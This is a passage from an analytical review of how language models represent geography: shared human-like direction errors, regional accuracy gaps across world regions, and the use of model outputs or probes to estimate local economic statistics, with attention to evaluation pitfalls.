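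*Geo-Alignment of Vague Cognitive Regions* (Karimi, Janowicz and colleagues, 2026) mostly compares models with each other. The researchers divided four areas into squares 20 km wide and gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash the coordinates of each square's centre. For the Alps, Kashmir and the Sahara, the models had to say whether the point was in the region. For California, they had to say whether it was in the north or the south of the state. Gemini was left out of the Sahara test because of the cost. For each pair of models, the table shows the number of squares that both placed in a region, divided by the number that at least one placed there.

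| Region | Overlap between pairs of models |
|---|---|
| Northern and Southern California | 0.79–0.87 |
| Alps | 0.53–0.60 |
| Kashmir | 0.23–0.64 |
| Sahara | 0.23 |

Karimi and colleagues suggest that California's division is clearer because people write about it so often. But dividing California is also an easier task, since a model can sort most of the state correctly using only the rule that higher latitudes are farther north. Low overlap elsewhere might mean that a model represents the region differently, or that it has trouble linking coordinates to places. California was the only case with a human survey, and the researchers compared the survey map with the models' average.

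These studies show that models can reproduce a shared human view of a place that has no official definition. Text must therefore contain such views, which makes it more plausible that text also contains shared mistakes.

### Three explanations for shared errors

Models may copy human mistakes. Fulman and colleagues think the bias comes at least partly from errors and simplifications in the training text, but they didn't look for examples. Writers rarely have a reason to mention the direction from San Diego to Reno, so someone who has it wrong may never write it down. Researchers could count how often the right and wrong directions appear in public training text, such as Pythia's.

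When a model uses a reasonable simplification such as "Nevada is east of California" to place Reno east of San Diego, the error comes from the model's inference, not from the text.

The second explanation is that models store places mainly by region and so independently make the same errors as people. Evidence that a probe's success on world maps comes mostly from country membership fits this explanation. However, the Reno error concerns states, and Modell's analysis suggests that Llama-2's activations contain location information at least as fine as state level. Fulman and colleagues also named each city's state or country in the question, so a model could have answered from the words "California" and "Nevada" even if it had more precise information about the cities.

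The second explanation also fits poorly with the results for Rome and Philadelphia. Italy is slightly north of the middle of the United States, and Europe as a whole is much farther north, so a model reasoning from the true position of either Italy or Europe should have answered correctly. All three models answered incorrectly every time. Copying the human error would produce this result, but the shortest route between the cities could also explain it.

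The likeness may also be superficial, because with only four possible answers, a model has a fair chance of making the same mistake as people for an unrelated reason, such as giving the heading of a flight. The comparison is also less informative than it seems because researchers disagree about what causes the human errors. If Friedman and Brown are right, people who put Rome too far south are reasoning from its climate, so making the same error would not make a model resemble a person with a distorted map.

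The shared errors on state and country questions fit the second explanation best, but the evidence is too thin to rule out copying.

### Questions that would separate them

Researchers need pairs of cities for which the explanations predict different answers. The table assumes that a model copying people would make Tversky's alignment errors, and that a model inferring cities' positions from their regions represents the continents in their true positions.

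| Question | Correct answer | If the model copies people | If it reasons from continents |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego to Reno | Northwest | Northeast | Not applicable (same continent) |
| Miami to Lima | Southeast | Southwest | Southeast |
| New York to Quito | Southwest | Southwest | Southeast |
| Philadelphia to Rome | Northeast | Southeast | Northeast |

The Reno question tests reasoning from states, but it is of little use here because such reasoning and copying both predict "northeast". GPT-4's usual answer for Quito fits reasoning from continents and is the opposite of the human alignment error, but GPT-3.5 and Llama-2 answered correctly. A larger set of such pairs would show whether GPT-4's answer was a fluke.

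Reversing the order of the cities would help distinguish the bias from flight headings. The shortest route from Philadelphia to Rome starts towards the northeast, so a model that answers "southeast" can't be giving that route's initial heading. Leaving out the names of states and countries would show how much of the bias comes from those names.

Researchers could run a more decisive experiment by adapting the invented maps that Stevens and Coupe used with people. They could train one model on each of two artificial worlds with the same towns, distances and directions but different regional borders. In one world, the border would put two towns in regions whose overall positions suggest the wrong direction between the towns. If only the model trained on that world got the direction wrong, the borders would be the cause, because the training text would contain no human mistakes to copy.

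## Accuracy by region of the world

Most of the direction tests used cities in North America and Europe. In audits that cover more of the world, models are usually less accurate about Africa and parts of Asia. Probes on activations also locate some regions better than others, but audits test the model's answers, so they measure errors that a user would see.

### Kilometres, averages and test sets

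As with probes, the same error in kilometres matters more in some regions than in others, but other measures are also biased. Scoring models on whether they get the country right favours large countries, because a 250 km error puts a Belgian town abroad but probably leaves an Australian town in Australia. Scoring them on whether they get the city right penalises regions where many towns lie close together.

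Whether accuracy differs significantly between regions can depend on how it is measured. *GeoAgent* (2026) tested six models that locate places from images. All six had significantly larger average errors in developing countries than in developed ones, by 792 km for GPT-5 Mini, but the shares of cities and countries they identified correctly did not differ significantly. Average error depends heavily on the worst misses, and a wrong guess about a remote island can be halfway around the world. In Melanesia and Polynesia, every model's average error exceeded 10,000 km.

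The median error is less sensitive than the mean to a few large errors. *Georeferencing complex relative locality descriptions with large language models* (2025) reports a median error of 0.89 km and a mean of 20 km for a model trained on Spanish descriptions of places in Mexico.

Overall scores also depend on how many questions each region gets. In *ListQA* (2026), which asks for lists of facts, 78% of the questions are about North America. A model that scored 80% on those and 40% on the rest would score 71% overall, but only 47% if six continents were weighted equally. Weighting countries equally would make Bermuda count as much as India, while weighting them by population would make the result for Asia depend mostly on India and China.

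Test sets drawn from English Wikipedia may also make the regional gap look smaller than it is, because a place in a poorly covered country probably has to be more prominent to get an article. The test may therefore compare minor British railway stations with well-known African cities.

### Recalling national statistics

Moayeri, Tabassi and Feizi (2024), in *WorldBench*, avoided this problem by asking the same questions about nearly every country. They asked 20 models from 2023 for 11 statistics, including population, unemployment and carbon dioxide emissions per person, and compared the answers with World Bank figures. Each model got 2,225 questions. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the official figure, the error is

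$$\frac{|a-b|}{\max(a,b)}$$

An exact answer scores 0, and an answer that is half or double the true figure scores 0.5. The table gives averages over all models and statistics.

| Group of countries | Average error |
|---|---|
| North America | 0.316 |
| Europe and Central Asia | 0.321 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 0.461 |
| High income | 0.346 |
| Low income | 0.480 |

The World Bank's North America region includes only Bermuda, Canada and the United States, so Europe and Central Asia is a sounder comparison, though the gap is almost the same with either region. The 15 countries with the smallest errors were all high-income. The 15 with the largest errors were all low-income, and their errors were nearly three times as large. In every model, the error was at least 0.1 higher in the worst region than in the best.

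Relative error probably exaggerates some of these gaps. If a poor country emits 0.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide per person and the model answers 0.2, the error is 0.5. If a rich country emits 14 tonnes and the model answers 15, the error is only 0.07, even though the answer is off by ten times as much. Emissions were one of the three statistics with the largest disparities. Access to electricity has a different problem, because a model can get nearly every rich country right by answering "100%".

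Small values can't explain the whole gap between rich and poor countries. Moayeri and colleagues found that errors rose as income fell for nearly all the statistics, and poor countries tend to have higher values on some of them, such as maternal mortality. The researchers also excluded the 11% of responses from which they couldn't extract a number. If models failed to answer more often for poor countries, the published gap would be too small.

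### News events and local languages

*TiEBe* (Almeida, Bonás and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on events in 22 countries between 2015 and April 2025. The researchers took the events from Wikipedia's yearly summaries and had DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, write questions from the sources cited there. For 12 countries, accuracy was at least 20 percentage points lower than for the United States. The largest gap was 41 points, and the Democratic Republic of the Congo was among the worst cases.

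This comparison is partly unfair because models can't know about events after their training ended. About 78% of the Congolese questions concerned 2023 or later, compared with 31% of the American ones. Almeida and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with only earlier events. Nine countries still trailed by at least 20 points, and the largest gap was 40. But excluding later events left only 31 English questions about the Congo, enough to estimate a single model's accuracy to within about 18 points. The individual country scores are therefore much less certain than the overall pattern.

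The nine models included two Qwen models from China, Mistral Large from France and two Sabiá models from Brazil. All nine showed large regional gaps, so the gaps are not limited to models from American developers.

Asking in the local language changed average accuracy by less than 3 points in 10 of the 16 countries where English is not the main language. Accuracy fell sharply in Amharic for Ethiopia and in Tok Pisin for Papua New Guinea. DeepSeek-V3 translated the questions and marked the answers, so its mistakes in Amharic or Tok Pisin could account for some of the drop. Its marking agreed with a human's on 88.5% of the 200 answers that both marked, but the researchers don't report agreement separately for each language.

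Refusals also complicate the comparison, because a refusal and a wrong answer both score zero but have different consequences for someone relying on the model. Qwen2-72B lost the most accuracy outside English, largely because it refused to answer more often.

*Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found a larger effect of language. It tested models in several languages on questions about nine countries, including where monuments are located. Most models did well on the monument questions in Western languages, but only GPT-4 was about as accurate in languages such as Japanese and Hindi.

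### Naming the city at a given point

*GPSBench* tests geographic knowledge separately from the ability to calculate. Averaged over 14 models, accuracy on tasks that need geographic knowledge was 75.8% for North America, 61.8% for the Middle East and 59.6% for East Asia. Models correctly named the city at a given position 14.7% of the time in North America and 2.6% in South Asia. When the question supplied the coordinates and asked only for a distance, accuracy ranged from 74.6% to 83.3% across regions, so arithmetic explains little of the regional gap in the knowledge tasks.

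The city test accepts only one name, even for a point on the border between two towns. Because South Asia is densely populated, a model that is wrong by the same distance there may be more likely to name a neighbouring town. Measuring how far each named city is from the correct one would show how much of the gap comes from these near misses.

### Have the gaps narrowed?

Nobody seems to have asked models from 2023 and 2026 the same regional questions, so there is no direct measurement of the trend. Comparisons between models give some indication of it.

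The most accurate model in the 2023 audit of country statistics had an average error of 0.19, so its error in its best region was at most 0.19. Its error in its worst region was at least 0.1 higher, which makes it at least 1.5 times as large. Averaged over all 20 models, the error for Sub-Saharan Africa was also about 1.5 times the error for North America. The most accurate model was more accurate in every region, but the relative gap between its regions was no smaller. Probes show a similar pattern as models grow.

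Later audits suggest that the gap persists. In 2025, Almeida and colleagues found that GPT-4.1 still had large regional gaps and was only 2 points more accurate than the older GPT-4o on events before 2023. In October 2026, *ListQA* reported lower scores for Africa and Asia across model families and sizes.

A more accurate model does not always have a smaller gap between regions. *AI Sees Your Location, But With A Bias Toward The Wealthy World* (2025) tested four models on street photographs. GPT-4o's accuracy in naming the city was 26.8 percentage points higher for Western countries than for African ones, while Gemini's gap was 9.7 points. The two models had nearly the same overall accuracy on a smaller sample of photographs. Photographs test different knowledge from written questions, but the comparison shows that an overall score can hide a large difference between regions.

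### Ratings of people and places

A model can give a country's population correctly and still rate its residents as less intelligent than other people. In *Large Language Models are Geographically Biased*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2024) tested models' ratings for 2,000 locations. Each prompt gave a location's coordinates, address and nearby places, and asked for a score from 0.0 to 9.9. Some topics, such as rainfall, had a correct answer. For topics without one, such as the average morality or attractiveness of residents, the researchers argue that an unbiased model should give constant or random ratings or refuse to answer.

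On the sensitive topics, the models tended to give lower ratings to places with higher infant mortality, especially in Africa, parts of the Middle East and South Asia. As a control, the researchers asked about things that should hardly vary with location, such as body temperature and the flow of neutrinos from the Sun. The models agreed with each other much less on these, so the shared pattern doesn't come from the format of the prompt.

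They combined three quantities into a bias score:

$$B = \rho \times \text{MAD} \times a^2$$

Here ρ is the rank correlation between the ratings and infant survival, MAD is how far ratings typically lie from their average, and *a* is the share of prompts the model answers. The table gives the results for intelligence and the average bias score over all five sensitive topics.

| Model | Correlation, intelligence | Bias score, intelligence | Average bias score |
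|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Gemini Pro | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0.65 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.09 |

A low score can mean that a model refuses to answer, gives nearly the same rating everywhere, or gives ratings that don't follow wealth. GPT-4 Turbo's intelligence ratings followed infant survival more closely than its score suggests. When Manvi and colleagues averaged the possible ratings, weighting each by the probability the model gave it, the correlation rose from 0.22 to 0.59, although the differences between places were tiny.

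Even on factual topics, an inaccurate rating doesn't prove that a model lacks the relevant fact. The models ranked places in Africa and India too low on population density, although they could give those areas' populations when asked for numbers.

*Regional Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) measures preferences with 100 neutral prompts that make a model choose between regions. The model has to choose even if it has no preference, and its choices don't measure how accurately it recalls facts.

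### Which countries models mention

Text can also be skewed in which countries it mentions, even if everything it says about them is true. Faisal and Anastasopoulos (2022) studied this in GPT-2 and two small multilingual models, mGPT and BLOOM, in *Geographic and Geopolitical Biases of Language Models*. For each country, they found the model units that best distinguished news sentences mentioning that country from other sentences. They then linked the countries whose units overlapped most.

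Many of the links joined neighbouring countries or countries with cultural ties, such as those of South America. When the researchers translated the same English news into other languages, the match with real borders fell by more than half for Russian, Greek and Korean in some models. Differences in news coverage can't explain the drop, because the content was the same, but translation errors might.

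Faisal and Anastasopoulos next activated the units for one country while prompting the model with another country's name, and counted the countries linked to the people, places and organisations in the generated text. Among 246 countries, the United States accounted for about 11.5% of these mentions. The ten most-mentioned countries had a larger share in the generated text than in the news sentences. Faisal and Anastasopoulos took this as evidence that models amplify the attention given to powerful countries.

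This comparison overstates the evidence that models amplify geographic imbalance. The researchers collected 100 positive examples for each country, so their news set was more balanced than ordinary news. A model that only reproduced the imbalance of its training text would still have looked more skewed than this set. The models do mention a few countries very often, though, which matters to someone in Peru who wants examples set in Peru.

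### Mentions, languages, names and official figures

Models may know less about some regions because their training text mentions those regions less. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) links factual recall to model size and to how often a topic appears. *Remembering Unequally* (2025) comes closer to separating the effect of frequency from that of region. It asks models to list scholars' coauthors and compares highly cited scholars with less cited ones in the same region. For the Chinese model DeepSeek R1, highly cited scholars had an advantage in every region when the researchers checked answers against the database OpenAlex. It was largest in North America for DeepSeek R1 and in East and South-East Asia for the American model Llama 4 Scout, so a model's country of origin doesn't predict where the advantage is largest.

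A region's population is a poor proxy for how often people write about it. In the study of news events, the rank correlation between accuracy and a country's population was only 0.15, compared with 0.73 for its GDP. Moayeri and colleagues found almost no relation between GDP and models' errors on national statistics. But they used an ordinary correlation, which a few huge economies can dominate, and averaged it over many models and statistics, each with its own noise.

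The place where a text is written can also differ from the place it is about. *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs* (2025) cites an audit by Longpre and colleagues in which, on average, less than 0.2% of the data came from South America. Yet South America was among the best regions in *ListQA*. Plenty of text about Brazil is written elsewhere, and a small set of South American questions may cover mostly famous subjects.

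Accuracy differs even between countries that share a language. *Evaluating Geographic Lexical Knowledge in Large Language Models Across 21 Spanish-Speaking Countries* (2026) tested whether ten models knew which words people use in each country, and the models generally did best on Spain. Accuracy was more closely related to how much digital text a country has when the questions were yes/no, but to how similar its vocabulary is to Spain's when they were multiple-choice. The sample of 21 countries is small for comparing these two explanations.

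Ambiguous names cause some errors about towns. In *GPSBench*, a model took "Rye" to be the English town when the question was about the one in Australia. Models were over 95% accurate when a question listed several towns with the same name and gave the coordinates of the correct one, so the difficulty seems to be noticing that a name is ambiguous. Variable spellings could also cause errors, especially for names transliterated from other scripts, but the benchmark doesn't report accuracy by spelling. Neither problem can explain much of the gap in national statistics, because few country names are ambiguous.

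Poor official data is a more plausible explanation there. Organisations sometimes publish different figures for the same country, so a model could repeat a published figure that differs from the World Bank's. Out-of-date figures probably matter less. For 13 of the 20 models, errors were smallest when measured against 2021 data, but even in an extreme case, switching to 2022 data raised the error only from 0.50 to 0.54.

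No published study seems to separate all four explanations. Researchers could compare towns from different regions that have unambiguous names and appear equally often in an open model's training text. They could ask the model where each town is, since locations don't depend on national statistics. If accuracy still differed by region, they could then compare the languages in which the towns were mentioned.

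### Retrieval and search

Moayeri and colleagues tested one model, Cohere's Command, with and without web search. Web search cut its average error from 0.416 to 0.231 and the gap between income groups from 0.15 to 0.02. If published figures for poor countries disagreed badly with the World Bank's, looking them up should not have helped this much, so low-quality official data probably explains little of the income gap.

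The gap between world regions was harder to remove. It was at least 0.1 for every model in the study, including the one with retrieval. A search tool can find only published information that the search engine ranks highly, and the model still has to choose the right figure. A model can also mention a source without consulting it. The average error was 0.465 in 650 responses that contained the words "World Bank".

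Better tools can also reverse a regional gap without shrinking it. *Large Language Models for Geolocation Extraction in Humanitarian Crisis Response* (2026) compared a rule-based system for finding the coordinates of places with an agent-based one. The table shows the share of places that each system put more than 161 km from the correct position.

| System | Africa | Europe | Largest gap between continents |
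|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 34% | 58% | 24 points |
| Agent-based | 25% | 0% | 25 points |

The agent was more accurate on both continents, but it improved so much more in Europe that Africa went from the lower error to the higher. The size of the gap hardly changed, so a fairness score based only on that size would not show the improvement or the reversal.

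## Estimating local social and economic statistics from language models

Governments and aid agencies need local figures on population, income and health, but household surveys are expensive and many places go years without one. *A satellite foundation model for improved wealth monitoring* (2026) used surveys from 34 African countries to map wealth, but its latest survey for Chad was from 2014. Researchers often fill such gaps with estimates from satellite images. Language models might also supply estimates, because their training text describes many of these places and researchers have already predicted countries' GDP from static word vectors.

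The simplest way to estimate a local statistic is to ask the model for it. Researchers can also fine-tune the model on places where the statistic is known, or leave the model unchanged and fit a linear probe to its activations to predict, for example, unemployment instead of latitude. Fine-tuning and probing both need labelled places, so a good score reflects some mixture of what the model learned from text and what was learned from the labels.

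### Adding place names to coordinates

In *GeoLLM*, Manvi, Khanna and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the smallest Llama-2, RoBERTa and GPT-2 to predict nine statistics. The models answered on a scale from 0.0 to 9.9. For most kinds of data this amounts to a percentile, so an answer of 9.0 for population density means about 90% of the places in the data are less dense.

GPT-3.5 performed poorly when fine-tuned on coordinates alone. For a point on Sixth Avenue in Manhattan, it estimated a density of 5.2, although the correct answer was 9.0. Fine-tuned GPT-3.5 answered 9.0 when the prompt also included the point's address and the ten nearest named places, with the distance and direction to each, all from the free map OpenStreetMap.

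The next table shows how each part of the prompt affected predictions of population density after fine-tuning on 1,000 places. The scores are squared correlations (r²). Unlike R², r² is unaffected by errors of scale, so a model that predicted exactly half the true density for every place would still score 1.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | Llama-2 | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinates, address and nearby places | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
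| Without coordinates | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.36 |
| Without address | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.38 |
| Without nearby places | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Coordinates only | 0.22 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Removing the coordinates made little difference when the prompt contained place names. The models evidently link what they have learned about places to names much more than to coordinates.

But some of the improvement doesn't require knowledge of the places. In the Manhattan prompt, all ten neighbours are within 1.4 km, while in a prompt for a Nigerian village the nearest is 4.7 km away. This spacing is a strong clue to population density. XGBoost, a standard machine-learning method, scored 0.32 using the coordinates, distances and directions without any names. Averaging the five nearest labelled places scored 0.11.

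The researchers also used satellite images of lights at night as a baseline. Here are the r² scores for some of the statistics.

| Statistic | Labelled places | GPT-3.5 | RoBERTa | XGBoost | Five nearest places | Night lights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population density, worldwide | 1,000 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.62 |
| Household wealth | 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Household wealth | 10,000 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
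| Women's body mass index | 10,000 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| Mean income, US | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Home value, US | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.14 |

Manvi and colleagues report a 70% improvement over baselines that use only nearby places or the information in the prompt. This figure matches GPT-3.5's average advantage over XGBoost with 1,000 labelled places. With 10,000 labelled places, the advantage shrank to between 7% and 19% for wealth and the three other statistics from household surveys in 48 countries. RoBERTa, which has only 125 million parameters, came close to GPT-3.5 on these four statistics, so much of the accuracy probably came from the labels.

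With 1,000 labels, GPT-3.5 beat XGBoost by 0.12 to 0.23 on the household-survey statistics and by 0.18 to 0.43 on the four US ones. The language model's advantage therefore tended to be largest in a country that already has plentiful statistics. Noise in the survey data may explain part of this difference. To protect privacy, the surveys shift the published positions by up to 2 km in towns and 10 km in the countryside, so a prompt can contain the wrong village name.

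Fine-tuning was better than giving examples in the prompt. On a smaller test of 200 places, GPT-4 scored 0.65 for wealth when the prompt included the ten nearest labelled places, while the fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.78.

Later methods try to reduce the need for labels. *GeoReg* (2025) combines a language model with a regression that needs only a few labelled places. *GeoGR^2* (2025) uses relations between places to refine a language model's answers to prompts like those in GeoLLM, without fine-tuning.

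### Economic statistics from activations

In *Revealing economic facts*, Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025) of the Bank of England compared Llama 3 8B's written answers with the predictions of a probe. They gave the model unfinished sentences such as "The population in Orange County, California in 2019 was" and recorded the number it wrote. Separately, they fitted the probe, a ridge regression, to the last-token activation at layer 25. They trained it only on places outside the states, regions or countries in its test set. The table gives rank correlations with the official figures.

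| Statistic | Probe | Written answer |
|---|---|---|
| Population, US counties | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Unemployment, US counties | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Income per person, US counties | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| Mortgages at least 90 days overdue, US counties | 0.71 | 0.41 |
| Businesses per 100,000 people, US counties | 0.68 | 0.03 |
| Life expectancy, EU regions | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Burglaries per 100,000 people, EU regions | 0.62 | −0.43 |

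The written answers did well on widely published statistics. The model gave the exact population of many counties, especially large ones, but for the other US statistics that the researchers plotted, it kept repeating a few values. The probe did much better on obscure statistics, and 50 labelled places were enough for it to beat the written answers on nearly all of them.

Buckmann and colleagues conclude that language models "know more than they say". But the activations may encode how urban and how rich a region is, rather than its burglary rate. A probe could then predict burglary rates by learning from the labels that urban, rich regions have more burglaries.

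Two of their other experiments help assess this objection. In one, they deleted some values from the table of county statistics and filled them in using the remaining statistics. Adding information from the activations reduced the average error by 14%, a modest gain, so the activations contain some information that the other statistics don't. In the other, they trained a small neural network on true figures for other statistics but only on the model's own written answers for the target statistic. Its rank correlations were on average 0.072 higher than those of the written answers, so access to true figures for the target can't explain the whole advantage.

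The probe did better on most statistics than both the reasoning model QwQ-32B and the model it was based on. QwQ-32B, which reasons in writing before it answers, used a median of 1,767 tokens per answer, compared with 8 for the base model. It improved on the three US statistics that the base model had answered worst, but not consistently on the rest.

In *What can LLM tell us about cities?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) tried a method between asking a model for a statistic directly and probing its internal activations. They asked the model for related facts, then used those facts to predict the statistic. This improved accuracy, but the model tended to give generic or random answers when it lacked knowledge of a subject.

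### When test places have neighbours in the training data

Suppose a country has ten regions with ten villages each. The regions' average wealth has a variance of 4, and villages vary around their region's average with a variance of 1, for a total of 5. A researcher trains on eight villages in each region and tests on the other two. A predictor that only averages the training villages in the same region has an expected squared error of 1 + 1/8, so its R² is about

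$$1 - \frac{1.125}{5} = 0.78$$

A predictor that averages the training villages in each region uses no information about a test village except its region. If the researcher leaves a whole region out of the training data, the predictor has no villages to average there and can only predict the national mean, which gives an R² of about 0. A random split would make the predictor look useful for places without surveys, although it fails there.

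*CityRep* (2026) measured this effect with 11 models that represent places within cities, none of them a large language model. The researchers predicted eight properties, including population, GDP and air pollution, in eight cities from London to Nairobi. They divided each city into a 10 by 10 grid and assigned each whole block to either the training or the test data. Random splits gave higher scores than these block splits for most models and properties, and changed the ranking of the models. Scores were inflated most for densely sampled properties such as population, and less for GDP, which had far fewer data points.

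Blocks don't remove the problem entirely, because a test place near the edge of its block can still be close to training places. Some properties also vary so smoothly that location alone predicts them across blocks. For fine-particle pollution, a model that used only position had an average R² of 0.49, the second best of the 11 models. For GDP it scored 0.13, while the best model scored 0.75. Without the position-only baseline, a score of 0.4 for pollution could look like evidence that a model had learned something about the city.

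Manvi and colleagues split their places at random into training and test data. They checked that no place was in both sets, but didn't keep neighbouring places in the same set. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 labelled places raised the nearest-neighbour baseline's score for wealth from 0.44 to 0.59, which shows how much nearby labels help. GPT-3.5 beat this baseline on the same split, which suggests that it does more than copy the labels of nearby places, but doesn't show how well it would do in a country with no labels.

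The kind of train-test split can also change which method performs best. The models in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models* recalled descriptions of training locations best when they received the coordinates as text, but did better in areas left out of training when they received the location as a list of continuously varying numbers.

### Language models and satellite images

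Manvi and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's r² of 0.72 for wealth in Africa with the scores of 0.56, 0.67 and 0.71 reported by three satellite studies. The margin over the best satellite result is so small that differences between the studies' data and splits could easily determine which method scores higher.

*Platonic Representations for Poverty Mapping* (Murugaboopathy, Jerzak and Daoud, 2025) used language models to estimate wealth in about 60,000 African survey clusters (roughly, villages or neighbourhoods) from 1990 to 2020. It measured wealth with an index from 0 to 100 based on household possessions and living conditions. The language models received each cluster's coordinates, place name and year, and wrote an estimate of its wealth with a justification. An embedding model turned this text into numbers, and ridge regression predicted the index from them.

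On a random split, text from the best language model gave an R² of 0.67, satellite images gave 0.63, and the two together gave 0.77. Text that an AI agent found on the web gave 0.61, and adding it to the other two made almost no difference. The researchers write that the language model alone achieves 95% of the combined performance, but on the random split the figure is 87%.

With whole countries left out of training, the satellite model's score fell to 0.45, and the other models' scores also fell most on this split. A 2023 study that used satellite images taken over time had reached 0.60 on countries left out of training, though with different data. The satellite model in this comparison used a single daytime image per cluster, so beating it doesn't show that language models beat the best satellite methods.

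Combining text with satellite images looks useful where the images are poor. Adding text improved the estimates most for the 1990s, when cloud-free images were scarcest, and also clearly improved them for Somalia and Chad.

Satellite models need a location-only baseline as well. In *Recoverable Geographic Location Information in Earth-Observation Embeddings* (2026), a predictor used numerical summaries of satellite data from the AlphaEarth model to locate farms in the United Kingdom with an average error of 157 to 189 km, even though its training data included no British farms. A model that predicts wealth from satellite images could therefore be partly recognising the region and predicting its usual wealth.

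Some language models can also interpret satellite images. In *Leveraging ChatGPT's Multimodal Vision Capabilities to Rank Satellite Images by Poverty Level* (2025), ChatGPT ranked 608 sites in Tanzania by comparing images of them two at a time. Its ranking was about as accurate as one from a model trained on features that people had identified in the images. The task tests ChatGPT's ability to interpret images rather than what it has learned about Tanzania from text.

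Even recent models lose detail within cities. In *Enhancing the Socioeconomic Understanding of Foundation Models with Urban Mobility* (2026), GPT-5.4 was given data on people's movements. It identified the broad dense areas of three US cities but understated the differences between neighbouring census areas.

### Memorised statistics

The exact county populations in Buckmann and colleagues' experiment probably come from published tables in the training text. Recalling a published figure is useful, but it does not show that a model can estimate an unpublished one. Researchers can score estimates only for places with official figures, which the model may have memorised. Memorisation can therefore make a method look more accurate than it will be in the places that need estimates because they have no official figures.

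Economists have studied this problem mostly with national and financial data. *Large Language Models* (2024), a paper on using such models in econometrics, found signs that the models had been trained on economic datasets. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) describes an experiment by Lopez-Lira, Tang and Zhu in which a model often reproduced past economic values almost exactly. Hiding identifying details or telling the model to ignore later information didn't prevent this.

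Memorisation is probably less of a problem for village wealth, because users have to register to get the full household-survey data and a village's average appears in far fewer documents than a county's population. But SustainBench, the collection that Manvi and colleagues used, already included village-level summaries of the surveys, and reports based on the surveys could reveal a region's wealth indirectly.

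Murugaboopathy and colleagues looked for leakage by checking whether accuracy changed with survey year, and found no clear trend. This check is weak because all the surveys date from 2020 or earlier, years before the language models came out. The models could have learned results from every period, and then accuracy would show no trend even with leakage.

*Seeing Is Locating* (2026), a study of geographic bias, used a more direct check for memorisation. Models favoured the test's published descriptions as often as unpublished ones, which suggests that they hadn't memorised the published wording. However, according to the paper, questioning a model can't rule out every form of indirect exposure.

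### Out-of-date knowledge and missing surveys

A model's knowledge of a place also goes out of date, so *Network-based Spatial Context Retrieval for Open-weight LLMs* (2026) recommends live data over a model's memory. Ordinary accuracy scores can hide the problem because rich counties tend to stay rich. A model that had learned only the income rankings from 2010 might still rank counties well in 2019.

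Changes in a statistic are harder to predict than its level. Buckmann and colleagues' probe predicted the populations of US counties with a rank correlation of 0.87, but predicted population change over the previous year with a rank correlation of only 0.52. Someone using a model to track the effects of a drought or a factory closure needs to estimate change, which may have happened after the model's training ended.

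Given the regional gaps in models' accuracy, estimates may also be worst where people need them most. Manvi and colleagues found larger average errors for places with below-median population density (1.09 points on the ten-point scale, compared with 0.94) and below-median wealth (0.98, compared with 0.88). These gaps are moderate, but Murugaboopathy and colleagues note that the surveys leave out remote areas, so nobody can measure the errors there with the same data.

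### What a sound test needs

To test whether a model can replace a missing survey, researchers should leave out whole countries or provinces and record the model's estimates before the new figures are published. They should then compare those estimates with predictions from location alone and with the last published figures. *Fake Date Tests* (2026) recommends testing economic forecasts on periods after a model's release, because the stated end date of its training data can be unreliable, but adds that there is still little data for such tests. *Can LLMs Take the Pulse of the Economy?* (2026) avoids leakage by collecting estimates of national indicators before the official figures are published, and researchers could do the same with a household survey.

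| Study | Whole regions left out | Figures newer than the model | Location-only baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manvi and colleagues | No | Not tested separately | Yes, the five nearest places |
| Buckmann and colleagues | Yes, states or countries | No, regional data from 2019 | Only when estimating small areas from larger ones |
| Murugaboopathy and colleagues | Yes, countries | No, surveys up to 2020 | No, satellite images instead |

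None of these studies meets all three conditions. Buckmann and colleagues come closest to a practical test with their small-area experiment. They trained a probe on figures for US states and used it to estimate figures for counties, as a statistics office might if it published only state data. The probe was more accurate than the written answers for most statistics. It was also generally more accurate than assigning every county its state's figure, although the equivalent shortcut worked well for many statistics in Germany. For population, the probe did worse than random guessing.

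The evidence supports using a language model's activations to fill gaps in statistical tables for well-documented countries, where officials can check the estimates against known values. Text from a language model can also improve satellite estimates of wealth, particularly where the images are poor. Its value in countries without labelled places needs more testing.

The evidence doesn't support using a language model alone to decide which villages receive aid. Even with 10,000 labelled places, GPT-3.5's average error for wealth in the GeoLLM study was about a tenth of the scale, enough to put many villages on the wrong side of a cut-off. Such decisions also need a range for each estimate, which *Beyond Point Predictions* (2026) provides for wealth estimates from satellite images. *CityRep* warns against treating benchmark scores as proof that a model is ready for policy.
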